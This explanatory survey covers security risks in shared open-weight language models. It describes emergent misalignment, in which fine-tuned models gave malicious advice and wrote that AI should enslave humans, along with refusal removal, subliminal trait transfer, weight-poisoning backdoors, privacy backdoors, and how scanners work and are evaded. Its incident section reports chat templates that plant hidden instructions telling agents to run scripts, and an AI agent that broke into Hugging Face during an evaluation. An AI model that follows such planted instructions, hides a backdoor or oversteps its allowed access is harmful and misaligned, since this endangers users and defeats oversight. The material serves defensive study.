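In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call behaviour "misaligned" when it goes against what a model's developers and users want.

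The journal version is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared in an open model from Alibaba.

When Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching computer security, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, but Nature Asia notes that how it spreads between tasks is still unclear.

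Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect appeared mainly in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and the paper suggests that smaller models do not reliably develop it. But an appendix to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights went from 0 to 40.7% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

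Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore proposes a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports refusals and ability separately. The paper describes the cause of the effect as an open question.

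The most useful practical result is that misalignment tends to appear late in training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning-rate schedules but did not find runs that stayed clearly better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Both results can be right, because a model that stops training early usually fits its training data less closely.

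Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal vectors for the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This suggests that some of the unevenness is already present in the model that the developer downloads, though the finding falls short of a warning system for new datasets.

Models that become misaligned through fine-tuning also keep some useful internal structure from the original model. In the Llama experiment, researchers extracted a direction in the original model's vectors that corresponded to honesty. Pushing the misaligned model's vectors in that direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

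### Models with their refusals removed

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags that indicate missing safeguards, such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". The count relies on uploaders' own labels, so it doesn't measure how the models behave.

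Safety training can be shallow. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and found that without its safety restrictions it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. A derived model can keep its parent's abilities but lose its refusals, so anyone choosing a model several steps removed from its base should check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

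Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing refusals doesn't by itself show such a purpose. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but similar models were still available in November. It did not respond to Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, objects in particular to the mass distribution of such models, since a determined criminal could remove the safeguards anyway. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing them, says the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

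### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Many developers fine-tune a model on text written by another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that reading or filtering this text is not always enough to keep unwanted traits out. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

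The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broad misalignment, and for data consisting of code or mathematical reasoning. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model or base models that behaved alike.

A network with two weights shows why the starting point can matter. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student both start with the weights (1, 2). The teacher then acquires a trait that changes its weights to (1.5, 1.8). On the input (1, 0), which stands for a question about the trait, the teacher's output rises from 1 to 1.5.

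The student trains only on the input (1, 1), where the teacher's output is 3.3 and its own is 3.0. The gap is 0.3, so one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.15 to each weight. The student's output on (1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.15, towards the teacher's, although (1, 0) was never in its training data.

A second student starts from (3, 1). Its output on (1, 1) is 4.0, which is 0.7 too high, so the same kind of step lowers both weights by 0.35. Its output on (1, 0) then falls from 3 to 2.65, whereas the trait had raised the teacher's output on that input. The 0.7 gap came mostly from differences between the two networks that predated the trait. Even the first student copied the teacher imperfectly, because its second weight rose and the teacher's had fallen.

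Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, that subliminal learning arises in neural networks under broad conditions. How often it matters in practice is less certain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found that the effect depended heavily on LoRA's rank. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training:

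| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt in the test | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Empty system prompt in the test | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Most of the effect went away when they switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, so the student had tied the trait to a word that appeared in every training example.

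Their title slightly overstates the case, because Cloud and colleagues' proof does not depend on LoRA, and they got their most reliable results from OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not disclose. The traits in the original study were also simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, as Nature Asia notes. For a developer who trains an open model on another model's output, the risk looks real but unpredictable. Using a teacher from a different model family and testing the finished model under several system prompts should both lower it.

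### What a developer can expect to inherit

A fine-tuned model most dependably inherits its base model's general abilities. It also tends to keep associations between words where the labelled examples don't contradict them. Fine-tuning readily overwrites behaviour that the new examples cover, which can reduce or increase bias in the model's decisions. It can also weaken refusals even when the examples don't involve them, so safety training is among the least dependable things to inherit.

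Neither the base model's test results nor a careful reading of the training data is enough to predict emergent misalignment or the transmission of hidden traits. The exact overlap in two models' errors is also hard to predict from their origins. A base model's accidental defects therefore may or may not survive later training, but an attacker who plants a defect deliberately can try to design it to survive.

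## Experiments with backdoors planted in shared weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor might sort ordinary mail correctly but let through any message that contains a certain rare word. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a system without accessing it, through what researchers call weight poisoning. The attacker alters pre-trained weights before publishing them, then waits for other people to download and fine-tune them.

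### What the attacker controls

Tianyu Gu and colleagues explored weight poisoning in computer vision in 2017. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied it for language models that others download and fine-tune. In their threat model, the attacker controls only the published weights and might present them as a copy of a well-known model or as a model specialised for some field. The victim downloads the weights, adds an output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on clean data. The attacker can't interfere with this training and afterwards can only send texts to the finished system.

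For the attack to succeed, the fine-tuned model must do about as well on ordinary texts as one made from clean weights, or the victim will discard it. It must also give the label the attacker wants when the trigger is added to a text.

Fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. Suppose a sentiment classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how positive the wording is, and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker has set w₂ to 5. The slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is a multiple of x₂, so it is 0 for any text without the trigger, and fine-tuning on such texts leaves w₂ at 5. Attackers therefore prefer rare words as triggers, since these are unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data.

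In BERT, however, almost no weights serve the trigger alone. Fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor also depends on, and the result can be the catastrophic forgetting that ULMFiT's techniques were meant to prevent. If L_P is the backdoor's loss, L_FT the victim's loss and η the learning rate, one step of fine-tuning changes L_P by roughly

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

When the two slopes point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. The attacker therefore looks for starting weights where the victim's training won't conflict with the backdoor, using whatever data is available to guess what that training will look like.

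### Results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base with three tasks. They wanted negative film reviews to pass as positive, offensive posts as inoffensive and spam as legitimate email. In one setting the attacker had the victim's training data, which is realistic if the victim uses a public dataset. In the other, the attacker had only a related dataset, such as Yelp reviews in place of film reviews. The flip rate is the percentage of texts outside the target class that the model puts into it once they contain the trigger. These are the results of the most resilient method, with accuracy as the clean score for sentiment and macro F1 for the other tasks:

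| Task | Clean weights: flip rate | Clean score | Same data: flip rate | Clean score | Related data: flip rate | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2 | 92.9 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 92.2–92.4 |
| Offensive posts | 7.3 | 80.2 | 100 | 79.3 | 96.7–100 | 80.7–80.9 |
| Spam | 0.4 | 99.0 | 57.8 | 98.8 | 60.5 | 68.8 |

In sentiment classification and offensive-post detection, scores on clean text stayed within a point of normal, so the victim would have no reason to suspect anything. The attack was harder to disguise in spam detection, probably because spam emails repeat their signals many times. When the attacker had only related data, the score on clean emails fell so far that a victim would surely notice. The spam attack also used 30 trigger words per email, compared with one per film-review sentence.

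The trigger can be an ordinary name. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the flip rate was again 100%, and clean accuracy was 92%. A company could in principle use such a model to get complaints about itself classified as praise.

The 100% figure depends on how the victim fine-tunes. Kurita and colleagues normally used a learning rate of 0.00002. At 0.00005, which BERT's developers also recommend, the flip rate on sentiment dropped to 65%. Combining the higher rate with smaller batches gave 63%, but a model made from clean weights also became less accurate, dropping from 92.9% to 90.9%. On offensive posts, the flip rate stayed at 100% when the attacker had the victim's data.

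Kurita and colleagues suggested two defences. The first is to use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that a download matches the original. This does not help if the original publisher is the attacker. The second is to insert each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and look for rare words that flip the model's label unusually often. The triggers stood out clearly in tests on sentiment and offensive posts, but less clearly on spam.

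### Why changes in early layers survive

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, investigated why a higher learning rate removes these backdoors. Earlier attacks computed the backdoor's loss from the network's final output, so most of the change ended up in the upper layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning mainly changes. Li and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor into the lower layers as well.

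They fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the highest rate recommended for BERT. On SST-2 the flip rate was 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for a version of Kurita and colleagues' method and 8.9% for clean weights. They examined the fine-tuned network layer by layer and found that the backdoor was still strong in the lower layers and had faded only near the top.

This supports their explanation, but the attack was unreliable. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.5%. When they poisoned the model with short SST-2 sentences and fine-tuned it on long IMDb reviews, a single trigger flipped only 15% of the reviews. Ten triggers per review raised this to 55.7%. The comparison also left out the part of Kurita and colleagues' method that changes the trigger's word vector, which had made their attack more resilient.

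Li and colleagues also made the vocabulary search much harder by using a pair of words as the trigger. Either word alone had little effect. Testing BERT's tokens one at a time takes 30,000 trials, while testing every pair takes about 450 million.

### Backdoors that work on any task

An attacker who publishes a general-purpose model usually can't know what people will use it for. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) got around this by tying the trigger to an internal vector instead of a label. A classifier built on BERT computes its scores, C Wᵀ, from the final CLS vector C and the victim's new output layer W. If the trigger always turns C into the same vector v, every text containing the trigger gets the scores v Wᵀ and therefore the same label.

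The attacker can't tell in advance which label that will be, because W doesn't exist until the victim trains it. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different vectors, hoping that each label would have at least one trigger that led to it. The attacker can find out which trigger leads to which label by sending texts to the finished system. Shen and colleagues reported that the attack worked on 12 classification datasets, with six types of model, including BERT, RoBERTa and BART, and also for finding names. They published a poisoned model on Hugging Face as a test, and the company confirmed the threat.

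*BadPre* (2021) describes another task-agnostic attack and calls the pre-trained model a "single point of failure" for everything built from it. Such attacks make sharing weights more dangerous, because one file can compromise systems whose purposes the attacker never considered.

### Partial fine-tuning and a filter for suspicious inputs

LoRA and similar methods leave the downloaded weights frozen, so they do less than full fine-tuning to disturb a backdoor. *LMSanitator* (2023) makes this point about prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra vectors at the input. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect. They poisoned models using IMDb reviews, fine-tuned them on clean SST-2 data and recorded how often the attack still worked, in percent:

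| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.9 |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 17.8 |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9 | 79.3 | 33.0 |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58.5 | 71.1 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 0 |
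| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA | Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 29.0 |

The attacks in these experiments were simple and had no special protection against fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning often weakened them, while LoRA left most of them nearly intact. The spread of LoRA has therefore probably made weight poisoning easier.

The last column shows the effect of a filter that Zhao and colleagues built, which works because the backdoor survives further training. They trained a second copy of the poisoned model on texts with randomly assigned labels. This copy learns nothing useful about ordinary texts and gives them probabilities near 50%, but the trigger still makes it very confident. The filter rejects any text on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 70%.

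The filter worked best against rare words and fixed sentences and worst against triggers that consist of a grammatical structure. When the attacker had the victim's own training data, the structural attack on LLaMA still succeeded 55% of the time. The filter also rejects some harmless texts, and BERT's clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.3% with the fixed-sentence trigger and LoRA. An older method deletes words that make a sentence improbable. On the LoRA version of BERT, it lowered the success rate of the rare-word attack to 20.7% but left that of the fixed-sentence attack at 93.5%, since a fluent sentence contains no odd words to delete.

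### Backdoors that enter through training data

An honest developer can also unknowingly publish a model with a backdoor. Much pre-training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can post documents that developers may collect. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

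Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more to an attack's success than their share of the training text. They pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

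The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with a harmful request only when a trigger followed it. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These experiments show that diluting poisoned data in a very large training set gives little protection, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack on a released model. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Other evidence on persistence is mixed. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training,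 especially in large models, but the researchers had planted these backdoors after pre-training.

### Weights that store the victim's data

An attacker may be more interested in the victim's training data than in the model's answers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pre-trained weights so that fine-tuning would copy some of the training examples into them. The basic idea is that if part of a network computes h = w · x + b from an input x, a gradient descent update on x changes w by a multiple of x. Someone who knows w before and after that single update can subtract one from the other to recover x up to scale.

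Feng and Tramèr designed "data traps" that each store one training example and then mostly switch off. This keeps later updates from mixing in other examples, as they normally would, so the stored example remains readable until the end of training. They fine-tuned an altered BERT-Base on a set of short questions and recovered several almost word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?"

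The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the stored text, and many developers publish theirs. With access only to the model's outputs, Feng and Tramèr could recover whole examples from simple networks but not from transformers. But they could design a backdoor that reveals with certainty whether one particular example was in the training data. That alone can be harmful, for example if every record in the data belongs to a patient with the same disease.

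The altered BERT reached only 78% accuracy on the question task, lower than normal, and traps that fail to switch off can ruin the whole training run. Feng and Tramèr tested only full fine-tuning. In another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) had the more modest goal of making it easier to tell which examples a model had trained on. They reported success with both language and image models, and needed access only to the fine-tuned model's outputs.

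Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what the weights can reveal about any single example, but it offers protection only if the noise is strong. Developers often choose weak noise because they assume real attacks reveal far less than the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr used a poisoned model in an attack that came close to that worst case.

### Scanners for open weights

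Ideally, people would check a downloaded model for backdoors before using it. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research on a scanner for open-weight language models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies on three signals of how triggers affect a model's internal behaviour. It first has the model generate text freely, because models tend to memorise poisoned training examples and may repeat parts of them. It then picks out recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers.

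*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the backdoors always produced a fixed output. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

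False alarms matter a great deal when most models are clean. *TokenScanner* (2026), a tool for LoRA adapters of image generators, detects 96.55% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10.95% of clean adapters. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 adapters on a website have a backdoor:

| | Adapters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 97 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 10,939 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged adapters would be malicious. A scanner like this can help a developer choose between two models, but a hub with millions of files would need a second, more precise check on every file the scanner flags.

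How well scanners work also depends on the type of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the first step of Microsoft's method on a model that wrote obsessively about a fictional series when a certain topic came up. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal vectors with those of another model made that text stand out, so combining the two methods might work better.

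Attackers can also adapt to a scanner once they know how it works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for triggers by examining the weights alone, without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two fairly small models. It found none of the 16 backdoors designed to evade it, and evading it did not make the backdoors less effective.

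A defender doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that models with backdoors also responded to words other than the planted ones, which makes a search easier. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly didn't respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger, and Li and colleagues trained theirs not to respond to half of it. How far a search can rely on inexact matches therefore depends on the attacker.

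Some newer backdoors would be hard to find by testing the published file. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger, so the model behaves normally until the victim trains it. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers put a backdoor in an agent, where it can do much more damage than in a sentiment classifier because an agent can operate other software. When the system date was in 2026, the agent carried out its normal task and also sent login credentials to an outsider.

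### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no scanner could find every backdoor, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

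One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. The altered model runs a signature checker beside the ordinary classifier, and the checker changes the answer only when the input includes a valid signature. To find an input on which the altered and original models disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature.

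This proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it. The construction does not hide the checker, so an expert who examines the weights might notice it, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

In a stronger construction, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the altered model from a clean one. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. The proof for another type assumes that no efficient method can detect a certain faint pattern in random-looking data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

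These stronger proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, which are very different from BERT. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether these backdoors would survive further gradient descent, the most important question for shared weights. They showed that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it, but a developer who downloaded such a network would find that only the new output layer learned anything, which would look suspicious. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers so that a defender can't efficiently trigger the backdoor, which is a weaker property than being undetectable.

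The proofs therefore rule out a universal scanner, but they don't imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if a backdoor's rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The model learned the rule from examples, so the defender can learn it by repeating the training. This means an attacker can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

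Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For a learnable rule with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. For a cryptographically hard rule, both had accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing.

But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and finding them is usually the main difficulty. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Kurita and colleagues partly did, so it offers more reassurance about poisoned training data than about a file from an unknown publisher.

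Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without having to detect a backdoor. A model's buyer can demand proof that the training, including its random numbers, followed the agreed procedure, but this is expensive and hardly practical for a downloaded file. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to the input, as long as the attacker doesn't know how much noise to expect.

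### From laboratory attacks to real ones

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. Shen and colleagues' upload came closest to a real attack, but it showed only that a poisoned model could be published on Hugging Face, not that one had harmed anyone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports the nearest thing to a real case in these studies, in Alibaba's popular model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's internal behaviour was most unusual on topics that are politically sensitive in China, which the paper attributes to deliberate training. This is censorship rather than a secret trigger, but it shows that a widely shared model can contain topic-dependent behaviour that ordinary benchmarks would miss.

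The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none exist. A successful backdoor barely changes the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so victims have little reason to look for one, and tools for scanning large models are very new.

Such attacks are also probably rare. The attacker has to persuade people to use the poisoned copy, the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, and the finished system has to accept text from the attacker. Many experiments make the attack easier than it would be in practice by giving the attacker the victim's data or testing a learning rate that suits the attack. An attacker who can get people to download a file can instead hide ordinary malware in it, which runs when someone loads the model and doesn't depend on how they fine-tune it.

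## Scans and incident reports from model-sharing platforms

In the main attacks reported from model hubs in 2026, attackers mostly used models to deliver ordinary malware, such as programs that steal passwords. None of these attacks involved a backdoor in the weights. Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which have a commercial interest in alarming people, so their counts warrant some caution.

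### How loading a model can run code

Developers have long saved PyTorch models with pickle, a format that comes with Python and can store almost any object, not only the numbers that make up a model's weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, such as fetching a named function and calling it with certain values. In a harmless model, these functions assemble the tables of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while the file is still loading. Python's documentation warns of this danger, as Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues note in *Beyond F1* (2026).

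Code can also arrive in separate files. If a model has a design that the Transformers library doesn't include, the uploader can supply Python files that define it. The library is supposed to run them only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Many models come with such files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) covers around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms, including Hugging Face and ModelScope. (A repository is the page and set of files that make up one upload.)

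Chat templates are a less obvious route. People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files, which contain the weights, the vocabulary and a template. The template is a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model receives. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that common GGUF software runs this program in a restricted environment, where it can't reach the operating system. The program can still add sentences to that text without showing them in the chat window. A malicious template can therefore make a model recommend a harmful command, or direct an agent that has permission to run commands.

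### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains no instructions to run, only a header and the weights, stored as numbers. The header lists the name, shape, number type and position of each table of weights. The shape and number type determine a table's size, so a table of 30,000 × 768 numbers at four bytes each must take up exactly 92,160,000 bytes.

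The loading program rejects a file if the tables don't fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program at the end. GGUF software reads only the parts of the file that the header points to and ignores anything after them.

| Part of the download | Possible harm | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with pickle | Code runs during loading | Yes |
| Extra data after the weights | Hides a program that something else must start | Yes |
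| Custom Python files | Code runs if the user allows it | No |
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions to a conversation | No |
| Configuration file | Exploits a flaw in the loading software | No |
| Values of the weights | Contain a backdoor | No |

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads.

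One account, Mir2k, had uploaded two "uncensored" models, each with a Windows program hidden after the weights in its file. The program could steal saved browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and record what the victim typed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次*, 2026). On the day of the scan, the account changed both models' templates so that every reply began with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

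The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen model. When a message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unclear.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title go beyond the evidence. Nobody has published a count of infected computers, and Hugging Face counts downloads, which can include several by the same person. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got a template that did not yet print the command, and later users still had to run the command. The timdedid models were dangerous mainly to people who connected them to an agent with wide permissions.

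Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the five repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face disabled them. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models.

The scan found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 655,000. All five were GGUF models, and Faisal reports that only 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. Both rates are low, but they are probably underestimates of how often people upload malicious models. The scan covered a single day, so it missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed. It also looked only for known tricks with templates and hidden data, so it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights.

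### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November, two days before the scan, the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had built malicious models and published them on Hugging Face. The agent, ARTEX, is designed for hacking and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The first upload was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama but contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later, ARTEX tested the code on its own machine, and it sent ARTEX's keys and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

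Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and triggered no warning from Hugging Face's checks. The company disabled 13 repositories that day: two made to look like usable models, nine tests, and two for storing stolen data. JFrog found no real victims and could not identify the person directing the agent.

Newer default settings would have stopped part of this attack. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused pickle files that call functions outside an approved list, and Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. Neither protects a user who has turned on trust_remote_code, which alone was enough for the second model's attack.

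### Fake copies of Qwen2

The strongest evidence of victims comes from a campaign that another security company, Pluto Security, described in October. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. As with the second ARTEX model, the code ran only if the user had allowed custom code.

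After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks had missed the attack because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the attack used ordinary-looking Python code.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. Some people's computers were therefore almost certainly infected. The small income suggests far fewer infections than downloads, although the attacker may have had other wallets.

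### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's statement of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software. The agent ran its code on one server, collected access credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

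Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent this was. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Hugging Face later published a 23-page report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the report's detail with OpenAI's much briefer account.

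Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, which is the main concern for people who download them, and verified that its published software packages were clean. These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company itself, which was still assessing the damage at the time. A successful attack on the hub could do far more harm than a few malicious uploads, because an intruder able to change a popular repository could reach its users without having to create a convincing fake. The company had also suffered a smaller breach in 2024, when someone gained access to authentication secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting AI apps, as Gülen reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (2024).

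Open weights also helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

### A flaw in the Transformers library

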